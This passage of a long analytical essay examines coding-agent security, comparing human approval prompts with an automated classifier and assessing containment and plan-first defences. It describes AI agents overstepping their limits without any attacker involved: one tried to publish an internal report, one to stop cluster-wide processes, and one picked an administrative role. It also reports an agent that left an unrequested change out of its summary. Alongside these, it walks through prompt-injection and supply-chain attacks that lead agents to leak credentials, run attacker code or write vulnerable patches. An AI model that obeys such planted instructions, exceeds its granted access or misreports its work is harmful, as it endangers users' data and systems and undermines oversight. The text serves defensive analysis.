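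Independent surveys are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet (the lead author is Yinan Wu, not Anthropic's Cat Wu). 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't, at 70% against 43%.

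In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, an average over all prompts overstates how careless people are with the dangerous ones. The 86% of testers who approved a clearly dangerous command give reason to doubt these self-reports, although those testers had nothing to lose. Neither survey used a random sample of developers.

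*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the behaviour of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

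People are sometimes more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the testers' rate.

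Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, such as reading recent bank transactions, and the session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions deserved refusal, which gave participants a reason to stay alert, whereas a programmer may see one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder, and people's judgements varied with the action. Of the 34 participants who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

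Prompts that show only a command may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't tell them enough to judge the action. For example, a command to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but even a careful user can't tell from the command what the script will do. When a developer compares its classifier with people who see only the command, the result depends partly on how badly the developer designed the prompt.

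People supervise agents by interrupting them as well as by approving commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who approves a bad command may still stop the agent a minute later, which can prevent further damage but can't recover a password the agent has already sent.

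### Serious harm in recorded sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. One measured the severity of the harm, from 0 for a reversible action in the user's own workspace to 10 for irreversible damage across a company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm rated 7 or higher as serious, which includes deleting rows from a production database.

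Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which alone could create the gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic didn't explain what triggers a flag.

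Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse.

The way the model graded consent could have the same effect. Suppose Mara's agent proposes deleting rows from a production database, and she reads the command and approves it because she wants the rows deleted. The grader might still count the deletion as unintended harm because she never explicitly asked for it. In auto mode, the grader might overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier, because both are language models and may share weaknesses.

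Other biases probably make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions are longer or involve larger tasks, each gives the agent more chances to do harm, so a comparison per session understates auto mode's advantage. Careless users may also have preferred auto mode, or may have stayed in manual mode with broad approval rules. The published figures are not enough to determine which bias is largest.

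Anthropic could have removed much of this uncertainty by randomising the rollout in August, making auto mode the default for a random half of eligible accounts and leaving manual approval as the default for the rest. It could then have compared all sessions in the two groups, or random samples of them, whether or not its safety systems had flagged them. Analysts would need to keep each account in its original group even if the user switched modes, because people who switch may differ from those who don't. They should also report harm per completed task, in case auto mode changes the length of sessions.

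If serious harm occurs in one manual session in 10,000 and auto mode halves that rate, such a trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if harmful sessions cluster among a few users. A company that can study millions of interactions could probably run a trial that large.

### Attacks that leave little trace

Even a randomised trial of that size would provide almost no evidence about targeted attacks, though it could show that auto mode halves the number of accidents. If one session in 100,000 contains a deliberate attack, 940,000 sessions would contain about nine, divided between the two groups. Attackers may also change their methods once auto mode is the default and they have more reason to study it, so records from May and June, when it was optional, are a poor guide to what they will try next.

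Successful attacks may be missing from the records. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, most attacks had to stay hidden from the user, and the organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's existing task so that they wouldn't stand out. If an attack like that succeeded in a real session, the user might never complain, the safety systems might not flag the session, and a model grading the transcript might classify it as routine work. A developer that has recorded no thefts can't tell whether none happened or whether it missed them.

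This leaves a gap in the evidence for Cat Wu's statement that the risks from prompt injection and data exfiltration were "far lower" than with an average human reviewer. The tester study used conspicuous commands, and the outside prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs had no human reviewers. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on Anthropic's models almost never succeeded even in bypass mode, which is equivalent to a reviewer who approves everything. Auto mode therefore had almost no room to do better. To test Wu's statement, researchers would have to give human reviewers and auto mode the same disguised attacks, in repositories the reviewers care about.

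### When the alternative is careless approval

Anthropic can reply that without auto mode, most users would approve nearly everything or switch the prompts off rather than review actions carefully, so they are better off with a classifier that catches many of the mistakes. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

The reply is convincing for accidents. In the tester study, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so users would have to give their agents nearly eight times as many opportunities for harm before auto mode's advantage disappeared. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so the extra work probably offsets only a small part of the benefit. The argument doesn't extend to people who read every command carefully, and Anthropic doesn't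 claim that auto mode can replace them on high-stakes infrastructure.

The choice also looks narrow partly because of how companies build these products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticises commercial agents for tending to offer AI safeguards as the only alternative to constant prompts. Developers could also make prompts more informative or limit what the agent can reach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half the answers about what would justify giving an agent more autonomy were requests for limits on its actions, a clear view of them, or a way to undo them.

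But giving users more control doesn't always make them safer. Yan also let some participants set standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who had to review every action. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when asked.

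The argument from careless approval is weaker against attackers, because different people make different mistakes. Suppose an attacker plants a well-disguised instruction in a popular package, and only 2% of users would refuse the resulting command. Among 100 users, there is an 87% chance that at least one refuses, and that person may warn the others. In auto mode, the same classifier judges the command for every user, so if it makes a mistake once, it is likely to repeat it, and no user sees a prompt. Anthropic can fix the classifier for everyone at once, but only after someone notices the attack.

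## Vulnerability reports and incidents

Vulnerability reports often come from outside researchers, who build an attack, try it a few times and write to the company. Such a report shows that the attack can work, but not how often it will. In the same way, a medical case report about one patient harmed by a drug shows that the harm can happen, but nobody can calculate from it how many other patients the drug will hurt.

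A single reproducible success refutes a claim that no attack works, but it is poor evidence of how often attacks succeed. If a researcher reports three successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for that attack's success rate is about 15% to 95%. The researcher also chose the attack because it worked, probably after discarding others, so the result doesn't show what share of all attacks would succeed.

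An attack's success rate doesn't show how many users the attack will harm, because that also depends on how many encounter it. An attack that works 80% of the time and reaches ten people will harm about eight, while one that works 1% of the time will harm about a thousand if it is planted in a package that 100,000 agents read.

### The August counterexample

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode within three weeks of Anthropic's article of 7 August 2026. The attack worked in most runs, but there were only a handful. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) called Rehberger one of the most credible researchers working on prompt injection.

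Cat Wu claimed that Anthropic had mitigated pretty much every attack. If she meant that no attack still works reliably, the report refutes her claim. The report doesn't contradict her correction a minute later that auto mode doesn't catch everything. It also doesn't contradict the commissioned test, which had no successes in 720 attempts, because Rehberger's attack was not among the test's 72 scenarios.

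Anthropic's reply is public only secondhand. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities to fix. Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network access control.

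Anthropic already recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when it launched the feature in March. But in August it made auto mode the default and advertised the result of zero successful attacks, which Rehberger thinks is inconsistent with that recommendation. Crosley considers Anthropic's reply honest but objects to the advertising, because a result on 72 scenarios doesn't establish how well the product resists attacks in general.

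Both messages can be true. But if isolation is the boundary, as in the reply, whether an attack is mitigated depends partly on how each user has set up their machine, which Anthropic can't vouch for. Someone who runs auto mode on a laptop that stores passwords has only the best-effort protection.

Wu's narrowest statement, in July, was that Anthropic had mitigated every issue its testers found, and the attack reported in late August doesn't make that false. But Anthropic now knows of the attack and has declined to class it as a vulnerability. On 1 September it released a version of Claude Code in which auto mode approves fewer kinds of action by itself, though Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that this would have stopped the attack. A claim that every known attack is mitigated would now need either evidence that this one fails or a definition of "attack"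 that excludes it.

Willison's later note suggests one such definition. On 30 August he accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions. A company could therefore truthfully say that it knows of no successful prompt injection against auto mode, even though the attack works. The attack uses a class of technique that the commissioned test never covered, but it has the same goal as the oldest attacks on developers, which is to run the attacker's program on the victim's machine. Users care mostly about the goal, so a company that limits its claim to one technique should state that limit prominently.

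### A malicious dependency

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on Codex that the company's red team reported to OpenAI in July 2025. The team wrote a malicious software library and used it in a small test project. When Codex worked on the project, the library planted instructions for the agent. Codex then made a change that the user hadn't asked for and left it out of its summary. The change only added a delay to the program, but an attacker could have chosen a more harmful one.

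OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the risk from an ordinary malicious library, and whether a person reviewing the changed code would notice the inserted code. NVIDIA answered that people can't reliably catch such changes through manual review. On 19 August, seven weeks after the first report, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and it planned no changes.

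NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment, since anyone who can get a malicious library into a project can already run code there. The argument is strongest for a library that ends up in the finished program, because the attacker's code will reach the program's users even without the agent. It is weaker for a tool that developers use only while building or testing. Such a tool is not normally shipped with the program, but an agent that follows its instructions can write the attacker's change into the code that users receive.

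OpenAI's ruling was therefore about added risk, not about whether the attack worked. A list of successful attacks on Codex should still include this one.

### Consent to a folder

When first opening a project, many coding agents ask whether the user trusts the folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) examined what answering "yes" allows in four command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, "yes" was preselected, and one keypress let a malicious project start any program its author chose, with the user's full privileges.

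The four prompts differed in how much information they gave the user. Gemini CLI listed the programs that the project would start. Cursor CLI showed a warning without a list, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI showed a general question about trust. An earlier version of Claude Code had warned about these programs and let the user open the project without them.

Anthropic declined the report on the grounds that a user who trusts a folder consents to everything the project's configuration does, so the prompt had worked as designed. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but argues that people can't consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. Adversa sells security for AI agents, which gives it a reason to make the problem sound serious, but anyone can check its point about the wording by reading the four prompts.

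The consent argument fails when nobody is there to consent. Companies often run coding agents on build servers, where software tests proposed changes automatically. Anthropic confirms in its documentation that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively. If a stranger's proposed change can trigger such a run, the stranger can attempt an attack without anyone accepting a trust prompt.

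Anthropic had treated closely related problems as vulnerabilities. Adversa lists three that the company patched between October 2025 and March 2026, all involving settings that a project could bring with it. In the first, a project could start its programs before the user had answered the prompt. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer. A malicious project exposes the user's passwords equally whether it acts just before or just after the user answers, but only the first case counts as exploiting a flaw, one with a public identification number, while the second counts as intended use of the product.

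### One technique, six answers

Later that month Adversa published another technique, which worked on six agents. It reported the technique to all their makers. The user approved a seemingly harmless action whose real effect the prompt did not show. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) gives the companies' responses as of 27 May.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Out of scope; a later version shows more of the action's effect |
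| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Declined, because the user approves the action |
| Cursor CLI | Declined as a duplicate of an earlier report |
| Codex CLI | Declined, because the user approves the action |
| Grok Build and Copilot CLI | No reply yet |

From these answers, a reader could count six known attacks (one per product), one (the shared technique) or none (because no company had accepted the report). Adversa AI says Anthropic rejected its report and then fixed much of the problem anyway. Adversa calls the fix partial because the new version still displayed some sensitive destinations poorly. Adversa also can't show that its report prompted the change, since Anthropic may already have been working on it.

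A company's list of vulnerabilities can therefore omit both attacks that still work and improvements that users have received.

Other reports never receive a ruling. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how hostile material in a third-party library led both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review mode to run a harmful program during a security review. The institute, which studies AI policy, found that its attack fell outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but contacted the companies anyway. It repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but did not give the number of attempts, so the brief shows that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeded.

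A vendor can also change its ruling on the same attack. In an earlier case, a researcher using the name Wunderwuzzi showed that hostile text could make Claude send a user's private files to an attacker's account. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first classed this as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Anthropic later acknowledged that such reports were in scope.

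Suppose a company receives reports of 100 different working attacks. It rules 40 out of scope, then accepts and fixes the other 60. It can then announce that it has fixed every confirmed vulnerability, although up to 40 of the attacks may still succeed. To evaluate the announcement, readers need three numbers: how many reported attacks the company could reproduce, how many it accepted, and how many still work on the current version. The company can use any scope rules to decide which reports to pay for, as long as it still counts working out-of-scope attacks as known attacks.

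### Attacks outside the laboratory

Incidents show some of what attackers have done, while researchers' demonstrations show what is possible. In several incidents, the weak point was the software release process, which tests of an agent's behaviour don't cover.

In July 2025 an attacker modified the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, to instruct the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker exploited an access token with excessive permissions, and the malicious code went out to users in version 1.84.0 but failed to run because of a syntax error. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The attacker's syntax error prevented the harm, so the incident is not evidence that the agent would have resisted the instruction.

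The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. According to the maintainers' advisory, the code collected credentials from developers' machines and posted them in repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. It also tried to use coding agents on those machines, including Claude Code, to search for valuable files. The package registry withdrew the malicious versions, and the maintainers tightened their rules for publishing new ones. Neither step protected credentials that had already been stolen, so victims had to replace them.

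The Nx attack came a week after OpenAI's ruling on NVIDIA's report. The attackers could already run code, but they still chose to use coding agents. It's unclear how much the agents contributed, because the malicious code also searched for credentials without them. Testing whether an agent obeys hostile comments wouldn't cover this attack, because the attackers prompted the agents directly, as a user would.

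An attacker compromised a release of Cline, another coding agent, in February 2026. The project had set up an AI agent to sort incoming issues, and the researcher Adnan Khan found that a hostile issue could take over the agent and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. He reported this privately on 1 January, got no answer, and published it on 9 February. Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed software its users hadn't asked for. Cline withdrew that version after about eight hours, released a clean one and revoked the credential.

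Khan's publication may have given the attacker the idea, which is an argument for private disclosure. In Khan's defense, Cline had more than five weeks to act before he published. The attack was known, because someone had described it to the developer in writing, and it was still not mitigated.

Sometimes the hostile text comes from a project's own maintainer. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction telling AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't. Claude Code's defences worked in this case, though the attack was crude.

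Harmful actions that an agent attempts without an attacker's involvement should be counted separately. Anthropic describes three that auto mode blocked inside the company. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. Another tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The third was asked to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control.

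These examples show that the classifier can prevent expensive accidents. But Anthropic picked them from its successes and did not say how many similar actions got through.

### How reports become public

Most people know only of the attacks that somebody found, reported and then published, and a company's disclosure rules affect each step. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in Claude Code not to disclose it publicly, and to report it through HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Under the rules dated 7 May 2026, researchers may publish eventually but should wait for written confirmation from the company. This protects users while engineers prepare a fix, but it also means that at any time the company may know of attacks that the public doesn't.

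The bounty rules also affect what researchers look for. In the May version, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the model's responses, and gave a separate address for reporting them. It also excluded dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a package that a project relies on. A company may have good reasons for such exclusions, since it can't repair other people's packages. But researchers who live on bounties will spend less time on attacks that pay nothing, so a small number of reports in an excluded class is weak evidence that the class is safe.

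Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, so the number of bounties is a poor measure of the number of attacks. In May the company was working on a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts, and it warned that it would probably close new reports about such bypasses as duplicates. These attacks were on the prompts that users see, so they don't contradict what Wu said about auto mode two months later. But the warning shows that an attack can be known and unfixed without appearing in the list of newly accepted reports.

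Duplicates contain useful information that companies rarely publish. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an agent and a second team, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws that such teams can find. That gives an estimated total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

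If one team finds 20 flaws in a coding agent, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. If only one flaw had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 300. Ecologists use this method, called mark and recapture, to count animals. With security researchers it will often give too low a total, because they read each other's work and look in the same places. Even so, a developer that published its rate of duplicate reports would tell readers more about what remains undiscovered than one that published only the number of flaws it had fixed.

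Bounty programmes began with conventional software, where an exploit usually works every time. Anthropic pays only for reports that it can reproduce. If an attack on an agent succeeds once in 500 attempts and the company tries it ten times, it has a 98% chance of seeing only failures. The attack would still be worthwhile to someone who can put the same text in front of thousands of agents. Researchers can report how many times they ran an attack and how many runs succeeded, and companies can repeat it enough times to detect the reported rate.

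Some findings never reach the company. Criminals keep theirs secret, and researchers may stay silent because they fear legal action or expect the company to reject the report. Failed attempts also go unpublished, so the public record can't show how much effort a typical successful attack took.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), who specialise in software security, machine learning, law and policy, argue that a company's own tests can't replace reports from outsiders, who bring different skills and see the product used in ways its developer didn't plan for. They also find that arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems lag far behind those for conventional software. They propose a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for passing reports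 to every company that a flaw might affect.

Anthropic's bounty program already includes part of this, such as a promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but its scope is narrower than Longpre and colleagues recommend. The shared system would have helped most with Adversa's findings, which concerned behaviors common to several products. Adversa first reported the folder-trust problem to Anthropic as a fault in Claude Code. After finding it in three other agents, Adversa decided that reporting to one vendor at a time no longer made sense and published its findings instead, which meant attackers could read about the problem as soon as the other vendors could.

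## Design limits on what a successful attack can do

Suppose the comment in Mara's repository completely deceives her agent, and the agent tries to send her access token to the stranger. The theft fails if the token was never on a machine the agent can reach, and we can know this without running an attack. Anthropic explains that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

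Engineers call these design limits containment. The argument for them is that even a deceived model can't cause a given harm, because the system lacks the means. Trained resistance, input filters and auto mode's classifier instead have to recognise an attack or a harmful action, so developers can estimate how often these defences fail only by sampling attacks. The estimates hold only for attackers like those in the sample.

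Test results may not show what a defence guarantees. In tests built for *The Same Zero* (2026), defences with the same attack success rate of zero offered opposite guarantees, and their usefulness on ordinary tasks differed by 100 percentage points. The paper recommends restricting what an agent can do over judging whether it should do it.

### The lethal trifecta in one coding task

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that it is dangerous to give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker who writes the content can ask the agent to fetch the data and send it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, and says the vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the way to send data out. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95%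 is very much a failing grade".

Suppose Mara asks her agent to add staff holidays to the calendar. The agent needs her access token to query the company's personnel service, documentation from a stranger's website to learn how a date library works, and a network connection to download the library. If the documentation contains a hostile instruction, the agent has everything it needs to leak the token. Mara can prevent this by denying the agent any one of these three things.

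| What Mara removes | Why the theft fails | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the agent gets invented staff records and a token that opens nothing | There is nothing worth stealing | The agent can't test the import against the real service |
| Untrusted content: the agent reads only material that her team has reviewed | The stranger can't address the agent | Someone has to review the documentation and the library first |
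| A way out: the agent works without a network | The token can't leave during the session | Mara has to download the library and documentation herself |

Each choice protects only against theft. An agent without a network can still delete Mara's work if it follows hostile instructions in the downloaded documentation. It could also copy the token into a project file that she later publishes, so preventing theft also requires checking what she uploads.

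Developers can also divide the three parts between agents. OpenHands, an open-source coding system, gives one agent access to files and another access to the network, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). This helps only if the system also controls what the agents send each other.

### Sandboxes, network limits and hidden credentials

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that isolates files and the network. A process inside it can read and write in the project folder but can't change files elsewhere. This prevents an attacker's program from installing itself in the user's start-up files, which would give it lasting access. The sandbox doesn't protect the project itself, so the program can still delete source code or read a password left in the folder. If the agent plants harmful code in a build script and the user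 later runs the script outside the sandbox, the code runs with the user's full privileges.

The sandbox's only route to the internet is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each connection against a list of approved domains. The stranger therefore can't have the token sent to his own server. But the agent can still send data to any domain on the list, and the proxy Anthropic described in October 2025 did not otherwise inspect the traffic. Many programmers need GitHub on their list. The attackers who compromised Nx posted stolen credentials in their victims' own GitHub accounts, and a list that included GitHub would not have stopped them. When a process tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code prompts the user for approval, and this prompt has the same weaknesses as other approval prompts.

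File and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic, as reported by InfoQ (2025), a compromised agent without network limits could send out the keys that log its user in to other machines, and one without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain access to the network.

A proxy can also hold credentials and add them to outgoing requests, as Cat Wu described. An attacker then can't steal the credentials and use them later from another computer. During the session, however, a deceived agent can still use any access the proxy provides. If a credential permits deleting a repository, the agent can request the deletion without ever seeing the credential. Users therefore also need to limit what each credential permits, for example to reading one database.

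InfoQ (2026) reports an exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible request to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside destination. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the agent's own user, neither the model nor a classifier had much evidence of an attack. Running the agent in a sandbox without the credentials would have stopped all 24 successful attempts.

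The main drawback of a traditional sandbox is that someone has to write its rules in advance. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that this requires anticipating which resources a task will use. It instead has a language model allow or deny a program's requests to the operating system as they occur. This suits a wider range of tasks, but it turns the boundary back into a detector, whose error rate testers have to estimate.

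The agent's patch leaves the sandbox by design, so Anthropic's claim that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is too strong.

### Patches that pass every test

Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, measured how often an attacker can get an agent to write a working patch that contains a security weakness. They took bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, and added a suggestion that looked like ordinary developer advice. An attack succeeded only if the patch fixed the bug, passed all the tests and contained the weakness. The attacker had one attempt and no access to the agent's internals.

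The researchers tested three agents with four models each, and all twelve combinations produced vulnerable patches. Between 18.1% and 62.9% of attacked tasks ended in a working patch with at least one of four weaknesses, compared with 0% to 6% when the bug report was clean. The highest rate for the specific weakness the attacker wanted was 56.3%, for SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.

The success rate depended heavily on the type of weakness the attack tried to introduce. Attempts to make the code expose sensitive information, for instance by writing passwords to a log, succeeded 15.0% to 56.3% of the time. Attempts to open the code to SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database command, succeeded at most 2.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents accept the logging request because it looks harmless and because agents often add logs themselves when debugging.

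The four models date from 2025, and the study used only tasks that each combination could solve without an attack. One of the models, Qwen3-Coder, also judged whether the patches were vulnerable. It flagged few patches written from clean reports, so general false alarms can't explain most of the result, though it may have mistaken some harmless logging for a leak. In a smaller test, telling the agents to write secure code reduced the logging attack's success rate only a little, from 54.2% to 43.3% on Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% on Qwen3-Coder.

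No file or network limit would have prevented these patches, because the agents only edited project files, as they were meant to. Someone has to spot the weakness before the patch is merged, and reviewers and scanning programs both miss some. Mara can still limit some of the damage by restricting what the finished program can do. If her calendar has no access to payroll records, a flaw in it can't expose them directly.

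### CaMeL: planning before reading

A sandbox limits what an agent can do after a successful attack. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. It builds on a design that Willison suggested in 2023, in which a privileged model does the planning and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

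Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The steps are:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
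3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records that the address came from the email. Before sending anything, it applies a security policy, which might allow known addresses and ask the user about others.

The program fixes the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), this guarantees that untrusted data can't add new branches to the program, though it can affect which existing branch runs. A hostile email therefore can't cause a deletion if the program contains no deletion. It can still supply a false address for Bob, which only the policy can catch.

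*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates these two kinds of protection in 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack from AgentDojo. In 97 pairings, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never put in the program, so planning first should normally defeat it. In the other 47, the program already contained the actions the attacker needed, and the defence depended on tracking and policy.

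CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that the interpreter works correctly, and that the policy forbids the right things. A malicious tool server violates the assumption about tool descriptions. The choice of policy can determine whether an attack works. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that corrupted the data an agent relied on succeeded 23.1% of the time under CaMeL's normal policy and never under a strict one. Users have to write and maintain these policies, and Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, says he finds that sort of task hard.

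CaMeL also completes fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without security policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which several agents shared each job. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Security policies reduce task completion further. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with policy checks on, about half its rate without them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. These tests connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may account for some of the failures.

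### Whether an agent can plan a bug fix in advance

All these tests used office, banking or maintenance tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers have applied plan-first designs only in simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions. But *AgentBouncer* objects that a coding agent has to change its plan in response to feedback such as failed tests. When Mara asks for a fix, the agent can't know which file to edit until it has read the error message, which may contain text from an attacker.

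The privileged model could write a program with a branch for every action the agent might need, but the guarantee would then provide very little protection. Garby and colleagues saw this happen by accident when a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. With policy checks off, the attacker only needed text that selected the right branches, and two attacks succeeded.

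Even good tracking of where data came from can miss an attack when the user has told the agent to follow a file's instructions. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking couldn't show that anything was wrong because the agent did what its user asked. Programmers make requests like this all the time when they tell an agent to follow the build steps in a README.

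*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more limited design for coding. A quarantined model reads outside code and documentation and passes on only a formal description of the functions, in which, for example, names can have at most 30 characters. A hostile instruction is unlikely to get through, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The design wouldn't have helped with the comment in Mara's repository, because her agent had to read the file to edit it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents can't be secured for now, and recommend building agents for specific applications.

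### When the boundary differs from the argument

An argument or a proof describes a model of the system, and the software on someone's computer may differ from that model. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues found that it missed some ways a program's choices can reveal a secret, including one through code outside the interpreter. They wrote their own interpreter with computer-checked proofs, which rule out that kind of error. Their guarantee still depends on a developer labelling each data source correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

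A system of agents can also be insecure even when each agent is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, and a second passed a summary to a third, which sent messages. The third agent treated the summary as its user's request, so an instruction hidden in the database led it to email the applicants' details to an outsider. On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected separately. None succeeded once the researchers made the agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel. However, the attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence than the explanation of how the channel works.

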